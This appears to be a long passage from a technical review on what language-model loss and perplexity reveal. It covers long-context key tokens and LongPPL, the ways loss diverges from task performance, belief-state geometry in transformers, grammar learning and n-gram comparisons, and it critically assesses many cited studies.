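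| Context length | Tokens that improved | Tokens that got worse | Fall in loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 53–55% | 44–45% | 0.038–0.048 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 52–54% | 44–46% | 0.032–0.042 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 49–55% | 42–45% | 0.023–0.030 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 46–50% | 40–44% | 0.019–0.023 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 40–45% | 35–42% | 0.012–0.013 |

More than 40% of tokens improved in every case except Yi at the last doubling, where 39.8% did. Hu and colleagues contrast this with human writers, who rarely refer to something said tens of thousands of words earlier except to pick up a deliberate hint.

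The falling share of improved tokens is probably weak evidence about the effect of distant text. The first 32,000 tokens of a book have the same context whether the limit is 32,000 or 64,000, so their surprisal can't change. At the last doubling, surprisal stayed the same for about a quarter of Yi's tokens and a seventh of the other models'. Among the tokens whose surprisal changed, the share that improved fell only from about 55% at the first doubling to about 52% at the last. This is close to the even split that very small shifts in probability would produce.

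In total, extending the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss by 0.12 to 0.16 bits per token, or 0.03 to 0.04 bits per character at about four characters per token. This is between the reductions of about 0.01 and 0.07 bits per character that the two Random Language Model fits imply from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The measurement used different models and a different kind of text, and it does not settle which fit is better.

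Nouns and adjectives gained most from the added text at every length, while punctuation and function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, mostly gained least. The first token of a word gained more than the later ones, except in function words. Given the first piece of "Rumpelstiltskin", a model can predict the rest without distant text.

Tokens also gained from repeated phrases. For each token, Hu and colleagues counted how often the five-token sequence ending with it occurs in the added text and in the original context. The more the added text increased the count, the more the token gained, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. With 32,000 tokens of original context, sequences of four to eight tokens all gave a correlation. A sequence recurs only if its tokens are in the same order, so this result differs markedly from that for the recurrent network of 2018, whose predictions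 barely depended on word order beyond 50 tokens.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that context affects rare words more than common ones, as long as the added text doesn't change how often the phrase occurs. However, they report positive correlations (0.33 to 0.46) between a token's frequency and the size of its change. This would mean that common tokens change more, so either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong.

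They suggest that growing overconfidence may explain part of the fall in loss. With longer contexts, the models' forecasts became sharper even where the most probable token was wrong. But sharper forecasts lower the loss only if they are right often enough. In the two-symbol source, raising the probability of a repeat from the correct 0.9 to 0.95 increased the loss. Sharpening alone helps a model that was underconfident, and the net fall in loss shows that the extra confidence was justified on average.

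### Key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, looked for tokens that gain a lot from distant text. They began with LongEval, a test in which the prompt lists hundreds of labelled lines, each with a number, and then asks for the number on one of them. Most of the expected answer repeats the question, and only the number depends on the list. When the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of the model Yi fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.49 to 2.08, but on the other answer tokens it rose only from 2.15 to 2.24. The pattern was clearer for another model, CLEX, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity rose from 1.31 to 2.59 on the number and from 2.22 to 2.24 on the other answer tokens.

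In ordinary text nobody has marked the tokens that matter, so Fang and colleagues select them with a reference model. A key token has to meet two conditions:

- Its gain from distant text exceeds 2 nats (2.9 bits), which means that the full context makes it more than seven times as probable as the short context does.
- Its surprisal with the full context is below 2 nats, which means a probability above 13.5%.

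The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the distant text. If distant text raises the probability of an unusual surname from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the gain is 6.6 bits, but a model still could not be expected to produce the name. On LongEval, a large gain alone identified the answer tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together identified them with 98.2%. In the 1,000-token example, the 50 dependent tokens meet both conditions because their gain is 7 bits and their probability with the passage is 1/2.

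Long-context perplexity (LongPPL) is a model's perplexity on the key tokens only, given the full context. In the 1,000-token example, it is 2 for the model that uses the passage and 256 for the two that don't.

Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens in US government reports gained more than 2 nats. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, applied both conditions to 10,000 such reports, about 328 million tokens. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference model and a short context of 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42% of tokens met both conditions. Another 25.2% were fairly easy to predict with the full context but even easier with the short one.

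These figures are compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that 40% to 55% of tokens improve, because the studies count different things. Hu and colleagues count every token whose surprisal falls, so a fall from 3.00 to 2.99 bits counts as much as a fall from 8 to 1. Fang and colleagues count only large gains. For example, suppose that 1% of tokens gain 4 bits, and that the other 99% change by 0.1 bits, with 52% of them improving and 48% getting worse. Then more than half of all tokens improve, but the 1% contribute 0.04 bits per token to the average gain, while the other 99% contribute only 0.004.

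Real text seems to be less lopsided than this, but key tokens account for a large part of the gain. If 1.42% of tokens gain at least 2.9 bits each, they lower the average loss by at least 0.04 bits per token. Hu and colleagues' models improved by 0.07 to 0.10 bits per token overall when context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. If government reports and old books were alike in this respect, that 1.42% of tokens would supply around half of the benefit of distant text. They are probably not alike, so this is only a rough estimate.

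Averages over so few tokens can be unstable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out any text with fewer than ten key tokens, because the long-context perplexity of such texts sometimes jumps to extremely large values. Qiao and colleagues used reports with 6 to 7,127 key tokens each (the median was 330 in about 32,800 tokens), so they pooled the key tokens of all reports before averaging.

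### Loss and performance on long texts

Developers have often cited a low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model can handle them. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on the same three extended models. They measured the loss on 50 books with inputs of 76,000 tokens and compared it with scores on answering questions about stories, summarizing meetings, and retrieving a fact from a list. The retrieval prompt listed 3,200 people and their cats' names, and the model had to give the name of one person's cat. The table gives the losses in bits.

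| Model | Loss (bits per token) | Retrieval accuracy | Questions about stories (F1 score) | Meeting summaries (Rouge-L score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 2.71 | 6.5% | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| LongLoRA | 2.89 | 48.5% | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| Yi | 2.98 | 38.0% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

YaRN had the lowest loss but found the right cat about one time in fifteen. LongLoRA had a higher loss but did best on every task. Llama 2 accepts only about 4,000 tokens and could not run the retrieval test, but its loss of 2.79 was lower than that of two of the models that received 76,000 tokens.

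Three models are too few to establish that loss and long-text ability are unrelated. Yi uses a different tokenizer from the other two, so its loss per token is not directly comparable with theirs. The comparison also favours Llama 2, which had about 4,000 tokens of context for nearly every prediction, whereas the extended models read the books in separate chunks and predicted the start of each chunk with almost no context. Still, going from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens of context lowered the loss of these models by at most 0.16 bits per token, while their losses at 64,000 tokens differed from each other by up to 0.23 bits. Differences in their tokenizers and in how well they predict from nearby text can therefore outweigh the gain from distant text, which explains the result.

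Fang and colleagues compared nine models on three sets of long tasks, with prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens. LongBench is mainly question answering, summaries and code; RULER is mostly artificial retrieval problems; and LongEval is the test with numbered lines. The table shows how each measure, calculated on 50 government reports, correlates with the models' scores. A good measure should have a correlation near −1, since lower perplexity should go with a higher score.

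| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Tokens with a large gain, without the second condition | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| LongPPL, reference model Qwen2-72B | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, reference model Llama 3.1 8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| LongPPL, reference model Mistral Large 2 | −0.79 | −0.91 | −0.96 |

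(The plots in the same paper show slightly different values for ordinary perplexity: −0.18, 0.24 and 0.27.) Fang and colleagues included repeated phrases because Sun and colleagues' results suggested that distant text might help mainly with copying. The weak correlations for repeated phrases don't rule this out, because a phrase that recurs in a report has often also appeared in the last few paragraphs, and a model can then predict it without distant text.

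A separate reference model has to choose the key tokens. When each model chose its own, eight of the nine had a long-context perplexity between 1.64 and 1.75, and the measure no longer distinguished them. This happened because the second condition limited each model's selection to tokens it already predicted well. The choice of reference model also affects the ranking of similar models. Mistral-7B had a lower long-context perplexity than Qwen2-7B when Qwen2-72B chose the tokens (2.68 against 2.99), and a higher one when Mistral Large 2 did (3.49 against 2.73).

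This comparison may make ordinary perplexity look like a worse measure than it is. The nine models use several tokenizers, and longer tokens raise the perplexity per token. Qwen, Phi-3 and Yi have larger vocabularies than the Mistral and Llama models, and their perplexities are higher (4.97 to 5.42, compared with 3.67 to 4.47). At least three of the nine models are also instruction-tuned. Cao and colleagues found that such tuning raises the loss on human text, but it probably helps on benchmarks made up of instructions. A fairer test would compare base models in bits per character.

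Qiao and colleagues avoided both problems by following a single model through training. They took a model with 1.22 billion parameters that had already trained on short sequences and trained it on about 100 billion more tokens, in sequences of about 32,000. Its long-context perplexity kept falling and its RULER score tended to rise, mainly on retrieval problems of medium difficulty. After the same further tuning, versions with more of this training were also generally better on long documents and on tasks with tools. The measure and the scores therefore improve together, but most measures improve as a model trains, so this does not show that key tokens are a better guide than the others.

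Ordinary perplexity can be a useful guide on short texts. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on school mathematics problems with 14 styles of worked solution to find which taught it best. The ordinary perplexity of the solutions, measured before this training, predicted the ranking of the styles fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 between low perplexity and later accuracy. The solutions averaged between 9 and 879 tokens, depending on the style, which leaves little room for distant text. Prasad and colleagues used perplexity to compare training texts for a single model, whereas Fang and colleagues used it to compare models.

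### Giving key tokens more weight in training

The usual training loss gives every token the same weight, although tokens differ in how much context they need. If a few tokens account for most of what a model has to learn from distant text, they therefore have little influence on training. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that this equal weighting is one reason models struggle with long texts.

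Fang and colleagues changed the loss to test the idea. They multiplied each token's surprisal by the ratio of its probability with long context to its probability with short context, up to a maximum of 5, so a token that distant text makes three times as probable counts three times as much. They trained Llama 2 7B further on books for 100 steps with either the ordinary or the weighted loss. Accuracy on LongEval was 24% with the ordinary loss and 46% with the weighted one. The RULER score rose from 38.6 to 48.3 with the weighted loss, but the LongBench score rose only from 26.6 to 27.2. After 200 steps, both versions averaged 36.9 on six short-text benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, the weighted loss improved LongEval but made almost no difference on RULER. Training with the weighted loss took 79% longer because the model has to predict each token twice.

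This is better evidence than the correlations, because the two versions differ only in how they weight tokens. The gains were largest on retrieval, where the answer is a string somewhere in the prompt. They were much smaller on LongBench's more varied tasks, which suggests that predicting key tokens mostly depends on the ability to look something up.

The comparison can also be used to choose training documents. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length*, kept the texts for which extended context improved prediction most, and trained Llama 3 8B on them to raise its context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model improved substantially on RULER, LongBench and one other benchmark. They found that kinds of text differ in how much they rely on distant context, so a long document is not necessarily useful for this training.

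*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) applies the comparison while a model is generating text. There is no actual next token yet, so the method compares the probabilities of all candidate tokens with short and with full context, and raises those that the full context favours. The rationale is that models see fewer long sequences in training and may favour continuations that fit only the nearby words. In the paper's tests, the probabilities of correct-answer tokens increased much more than those of other tokens.

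### Confident mistakes

Fang and colleagues attribute perplexity's failure on long texts to averaging, and consider surprisal itself a sound measure. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) agree in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that averaging hides errors, but argue that confidence is also a problem.

Their argument about averages concerns a task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. It relies on a theorem about transformers with common ways of encoding position. If two long inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's forecasts for them are almost the same. Suppose a model copies a particular string of N bits correctly and with confidence, however large N is. Changing one bit alters only 1/N of the positions, so for large N the forecasts barely change and the model writes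 out the original string instead of the altered one. But only one bit is wrong, and its surprisal has an upper limit because computers don't let probabilities reach zero. Averaging divides that surprisal by N, so the loss on the altered string approaches the loss on the original as N grows.

Suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 binary digits, with a loss of 0.01 bits on each of 999 digits and 10 bits on the one it gets wrong. Its average loss is (9.99 + 10) / 1,000 ≈ 0.02 bits per digit, which is very low even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues observed this effect in a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 digits. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend with more noise, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer too early.

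The argument about confidence needs only a single yes-or-no answer. If a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c, then

loss = −a log₂ c − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − c).

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.97 bits. A model that is right 70% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.95 has a higher loss, 1.35 bits, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.3 bits. It would need an accuracy of 79% at that confidence to match the first model. Underconfidence can also give a more accurate model a higher loss. A model with an accuracy of 90% and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.80 bits, while one with an accuracy of 80% and a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.72 bits.

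The loss should penalize confident errors heavily when it is used to measure how many bits a text requires. That penalty makes it misleading for choosing the model that gives the most correct answers.

Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string of at most 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, a task called parity. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and tested each version on new strings, some of the same lengths and some of 128 bits. On the familiar lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so versions with lower loss tended to give better answers. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version on these longer strings had one of the highest losses and was also among the most confident.

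Parity is an extreme test, because changing any single bit changes the answer, and the long strings were eight times as long as any in training. The correlation of −0.94 is more relevant to new text that is similar to the training text. Long documents can fall between these cases, since developers often train a model mostly on short sequences and extend its context afterwards. Qiao and colleagues, for example, trained their model on 370 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 before moving to longer ones.

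## What kinds of structure a model learns as its loss falls

In a 2023 podcast interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Suppose a text contains "17 × 24 = 408". A model that can multiply has almost no loss on the answer, while a model that has learned only that such answers have three digits has a loss of almost 10 bits. Arithmetic, grammar and facts about the world all make text more predictable, so a model can lower its loss by learning them.

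A perfect predictor must learn every regularity that helps predict text, because any it missed would raise its loss above the entropy. Real models have an excess loss of unknown size, and they can reduce it by learning anything that makes text predictable, including how often common phrases occur. Learning a multiplication that comes up once in a million tokens lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the average loss to find out which regularities a model has learned.

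### Probability and grammar

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue against probability as a guide to grammar. English speakers accept the sentence as grammatical, though it makes no sense, but reject the same words in reverse order. Neither string had occurred in English before, so Chomsky argued that any statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English.

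A table of counts that contains neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reverse treats the two as equally improbable. Fernando Pereira's *Formal Grammar and Information Theory* (2000) describes a model that predicts each word from the previous one through 16 hidden classes. Words that behave alike can share a class, so the model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability without having seen the pair. After training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reverse, a difference of 17.6 bits.

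Pereira's result refutes the claim about all statistical models, but it does not make probability a measure of grammaticality. A common mistake can be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual. In an example from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons.

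They explain this with a simple model of writing. A writer has a message m in mind and usually produces the one correct sentence for it. With a small probability ε, the writer makes an error, which leads to one of K possible wrong versions. Then, approximately,

P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε),

P(a particular version with one error) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K.

The correct sentence is K/ε times as probable as the wrong one, because the probability of their shared message cancels. With ε = 0.01 and K = 50, it is 5,000 times as probable, or about 12 bits less surprising. Comparing two sentences with the same message therefore isolates the grammar. If the messages differ, a correct sentence can be less probable than the error, as it would be with these values if its message were a million times rarer.

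Some critics, including the linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues, object that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another. They argue that if models had learned grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the model of writing above, no such threshold exists even for a perfect predictor. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, the difference between them tracked human judgements, and probability separated unpaired sentences poorly.

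Chomsky's example therefore shows that we can't tell whether a sentence is grammatical from its probability alone, but a model trained on prediction may still have learned grammar. The paired sentences show that models respond to grammatical errors, though a model may prefer the correct sentence in any one pair because it has learned a general rule or because it has seen a similar phrase.

### What a perfect predictor has to keep track of

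Researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss exactly if they generate the text from a known source. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a source that repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, a 1, and a random bit. A typical output is 010011011010. The source is a hidden Markov model, which moves between internal states according to fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each move. A reader sees the symbols but not the states.

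Once a reader knows the position in the cycle, only the random bit is uncertain, so the entropy rate is one third of a bit per symbol. It takes three symbols to be sure of the position:

| Preceding symbols known | Lowest possible loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 or more | 0.333 |

A predictor that reaches a loss of 0.333 has to keep a running estimate of where it is in the cycle. This estimate is a probability distribution over the hidden states, called its belief state. Two contexts can have the same next-symbol probabilities but different belief states. After 01, the next symbol must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After 10, they are also equally likely, because either the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 follows. If the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the symbol after it is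 certainly 0 in the first case (010) and certainly 1 in the second (100). A model that treated 01 and 10 alike could still predict the next symbol as well as possible, but it would predict the one after it much worse.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such estimates. They trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states and three symbols, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. At each position, they took the 64 numbers that represent the context in the network's last layer and fitted a linear formula that converts them into the three probabilities of the correct belief state. The results reproduced the fractal. The match improved gradually during training and held when they fitted the formula on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the contexts.

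A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Any two symbols are statistically independent, so a count of pairs, like the one Scheibner and colleagues made for characters, would show no structure. The lowest possible loss is nevertheless two thirds of a bit per symbol, because every third symbol is determined by the two before it. The optimal predictor has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between contexts inside the trained network closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). For both sources, versions of the network with a loss closer to the theoretical minimum represented the belief states more accurately.

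These experiments support a precise form of Sutskever's argument, because training on next-token prediction alone led the networks to represent the hidden state of the source, including distinctions that matter only for later predictions. The experiments do not show that the networks use this representation to make their predictions. A linear representation is also not necessary for a low loss, since a hand-built transformer solves the second source perfectly without one. The sources had only three to five hidden states. A full belief state for English would need more dimensions than any network has, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version.

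### From toy sources towards real text

One way a model can compress what it represents is to track independent parts separately. Suppose five hidden processes run side by side, each with three states. Together they have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a probability distribution over all of them takes 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, five separate distributions contain the same information in 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on such a source, with each combination of the five outputs merged into a single token. Nothing in the training data marked the tokens as having parts. Nearly all the variation inside the networks nevertheless came to lie in about ten dimensions, with a separate group of dimensions for each process.

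When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the best predictions required more than the ten-number summary. The networks still used that summary early in training and added dimensions only later. A model can thus reduce its loss substantially with a simplified account of the source, then reduce it further by learning the interactions that this account leaves out.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the test closer to language. Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google, wrote 400,000 passages of 256 tokens while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 95%, and otherwise it switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The passages read like ordinary text but contain a hidden variable whose value Jerpelea knew at every token.

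A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained only on these passages. A linear formula applied to its internal activations identified the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities and the rules of the ring would achieve 76%, and random guessing 12.5%. Some of this accuracy does not depend on the ring, because a second model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached 52%. The way the first model arranges the eight directions is better evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each active direction and looked for a circle among the averages. Out of 2,520 possible orders, the true order fitted best, while for the second model it did not stand out. Each token carries only 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the active direction, so a model can learn structure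 of this kind while its loss changes very little.

There is less evidence for models trained on real text, where nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of internal features arranged like belief states and found 13 candidates. In a few of them, position within the arrangement predicted the model's behaviour better than any single feature did, which the paper calls preliminary evidence.

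### Grammars that nobody showed the model

Sentences contain phrases within phrases, nesting that hidden Markov models lack. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used context-free grammars, which generate strings as trees, as the grammars of the Random Language Model do. Their hardest grammar has seven levels and only three visible symbols, and its strings can be hundreds of symbols long. Most short stretches fit several rules, so a reader has to consider the whole string to work out its structure.

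Since Allen-Zhu and Li knew the true probabilities, they could measure the excess loss directly. A network with GPT-2's design came within 0.01 bits per symbol of the minimum on the hardest grammar, and versions that encode the relative positions of symbols came within 0.001. Linear formulas applied to the last layer recovered the hidden symbols above each position with 86% to 100% accuracy, depending on the level. The same procedure on an untrained network gave 45% to 71%, so some of the accuracy comes from the procedure itself.

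Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the ends of phrases attend most strongly to the ends of neighbouring phrases. This resembles dynamic programming, the textbook parsing method, which solves short stretches first and combines them. They conclude that the networks learn a similar algorithm. But in one of their own comparisons, a version with attention weights fixed in advance, so they could not depend on where the phrases ended, had a lower excess loss than ordinary GPT-2 on the same grammar. This weakens their conclusion, because it shows that a network can reach a very low loss without attention that depends on phrase boundaries, though such attention may still help.

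Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, propose that a network could discover a deep hierarchy from strings alone by starting with short ones. Pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relationship to the rest of the text, so a learner can group them, replace each group with a single symbol, and repeat one level up. The amount of training data their networks needed agreed with the theory. The networks were trained on labelled examples to name the symbol at the top of the tree, so the result does not carry over directly to next-token prediction. In related work on simpler grammars, learning became practically impossible when researchers chose the rules so that short strings carried no information about the answer.

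If this mechanism also operates in language models, they learn hierarchical structure through local statistics, so the two are not competing explanations for a fall in loss.

### Frequencies first, longer patterns later

The order in which models learn real text is consistent with this. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of four models first moved towards each token's overall frequency, regardless of context, and then away from it. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) extended the comparison to pairs of tokens, using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training.

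Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 copies of language models saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and three different designs. For words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training, they compared each model's probability with the word's frequency in the training data, both on its own and following the one, two, three or four words before it. The models' probabilities first most closely matched the frequencies of single words, then those of pairs, then triples, and so on up to strings of five. The larger a model was, the further its probabilities eventually moved from the frequencies of short strings.

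Michaelov and colleagues then tried to reproduce the models' log-probabilities from each word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The share of the variation between words that these three measures explained peaked early in training, at 86% to 98%. It then fell but stayed above half, even for the largest models.

The true probabilities of words are also related to frequencies and short strings, so even a perfect predictor would show a strong correlation with them. The correlation therefore does not show that they make up half of what a large model has learned. The test sentences also stood alone, so the larger models had no earlier paragraphs to use.

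*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests more directly how well counts of short strings can reproduce a transformer's predictions. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and compared its most probable next token with the predictions of rules based on counts. A rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and may keep each one, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". The table shows how often the transformer's most probable token matched the rule's.

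| Rules available | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest string found in the training data | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Best string of recent tokens, any length | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops tokens | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Best rule, wildcards included | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

A slightly different way of choosing the best rule raised the last figure to 79%, and the figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%. Only the first row describes a method that could predict text by itself. In the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule for each token from as many as 378 candidates after seeing the transformer's forecast. The gap between 56.7% and 78.0% therefore measures how much depends on choosing the right rule, which the transformer must somehow do from the context. Nguyen says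 the rules describe the forecasts but do not explain them.

Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to the rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context but kept approaching those with six or seven.

Models may learn short patterns first because networks have a built-in preference for simple statistics. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that models instead learn the most frequent patterns in the data first. Simple patterns tend to occur often, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in natural text.

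*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a quantitative reason why models need more data to learn long patterns. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P between tokens. A real correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, so one that is half as strong takes four times as much text to detect. Correlations weaken with distance, so a model with more training data can use tokens further back. This would help explain why the model that Scheibner and colleagues followed through training was slow to improve at long contexts.

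### Grammar tests and loss

Tests with paired sentences can show whether a lower loss brings better grammar. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 sets of such tests. A simple one compares "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with the same sentence using "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Others require a model to meet several conditions. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. They stumble less if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", or if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked". A model passes if its surprisal at "found" falls in both cases and the two changes interact in the expected way. Random answers would pass about a quarter of the tests. A model that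 relies only on strings of five words would fail most of them.

One study trained four kinds of neural network on 1 million to 42 million tokens of news. They included an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads plain text, and an RNNG, which also learns from the parse tree of every sentence. The RNNG did better than the LSTM on the grammar tests, although its perplexity was higher at every size of training set: 122 against 98 with 1 million tokens, and 70 against 57 with 42 million. The gap at 42 million tokens is about 0.3 bits per token. Across all the models, the kind of network affected the grammar score much more than the amount of data did. One of the models that learned from parse trees matched the score of a model trained on about 100 times as much plain text.

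Hu and colleagues approximated the RNNG's probabilities by considering only the most promising of each sentence's many possible parse trees, so the perplexity they reported for it is probably somewhat too high. GPT-2's perplexity is not comparable with those of the other three networks, because GPT-2 splits words into smaller tokens.

Later work on small models removed some of these problems and still found a gap between perplexity and grammar scores. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), all the models used GPT-2's tokens. Models trained on the same data had very similar perplexities, but their grammar scores "differ dramatically". More data improved both measures. *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) compared several models that learn from parse trees and found that some with better perplexity had worse grammar scores. But in both papers, the researchers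 calculated some models' perplexity with the correct parse tree supplied, which is not the same as predicting plain text. The near-zero correlation that Schaeffer and Koyejo found on a grammar test also suggests a gap.

The two measures can diverge because rare tokens have little weight in the average, as with key tokens in long documents. If one token in 200 depends on agreement with a distant subject, a model that splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are" has an average loss only 0.005 bits per token higher than one that has learned the rule. The average losses of two networks can easily differ by 60 times that amount for other reasons, such as how well they predict names.

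Loss is a reasonable guide to how much grammar a model learns when one kind of model is trained on more and more data, but it is a poor guide for comparing different designs with similar loss.

### Does the shape of a story set its entropy?

Grammar explains why some words fit a sentence, but texts are also organised above the level of the sentence. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* proposes that this organisation accounts for a major part of how unpredictable text is. In the study, a language model divided each of 925 Reddit stories into at most four coherent chunks, then divided each chunk in the same way, down to single tokens. This gave every story a tree with at least seven levels.

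They compared these trees with random ones. To split n tokens into K chunks at random, place K − 1 dividers anywhere among the tokens, so that some chunks may be empty. The number of possible arrangements is

Z = (n + K − 1)! / [n! (K − 1)!],

and each is equally likely, so the split has an entropy of ln Z. Adding up the entropies of all the splits in a tree gives a total that grows in proportion to the length of the text. For K = 4, it is about 2.5 nats per token. The measured loss of Llama 3.3 70B on the same stories was 2.56.

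The researchers chose K to make the chunk sizes of random trees as similar as possible to those of the real trees, not to produce this match. K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, 4 for the Reddit stories and 6 for modern poems. The loss rises in the same order, and in all four cases it is close to the entropy of the random trees.

Chunk sizes alone reveal little about meaning, however. Cutting the Reddit stories at random produced chunk sizes that fitted the theory slightly better than those of the meaningful chunks. The meaningful chunks preserved many more complete clauses, but the entropy calculation does not reflect this.

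A more serious problem is that the tree entropy counts ways of dividing a text, while the loss measures uncertainty about its words. If a program always divides the same text in the same way, the text determines the tree, and

entropy of the text = entropy of the tree + entropy of the words given the tree.

The tree can't account for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats. If it did, only 0.06 nats per token would be left for the words, and someone who knew only the chunk lengths could reconstruct most of the story, even though they couldn't tell from those lengths whether the hero is a detective or a dragon.

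The figure of 2.5 nats is also too high as a measure of how texts divide, because it counts empty chunks. For example, two tokens and three dividers can form ten arrangements, which have an entropy of 2.3 nats if all are equally likely. Six of these separate the tokens and four leave them together, so the entropy of how the text divides is only 0.67 nats. The rest is uncertainty about which of the four chunks are empty, which doesn't affect how the text divides. For long texts, the number of trees with two to four non-empty chunks at each split grows about 6.7-fold with each added token, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 6.7, or 1.9 nats per token, however likely each tree is.

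The match also depends on the tokenizer. For a given K, the tree entropy per token is the same whatever the tokens are, but the loss per token differed between the two tokenizers Liu and colleagues used. The agreement between 2.5 and 2.56 is therefore most likely a coincidence.

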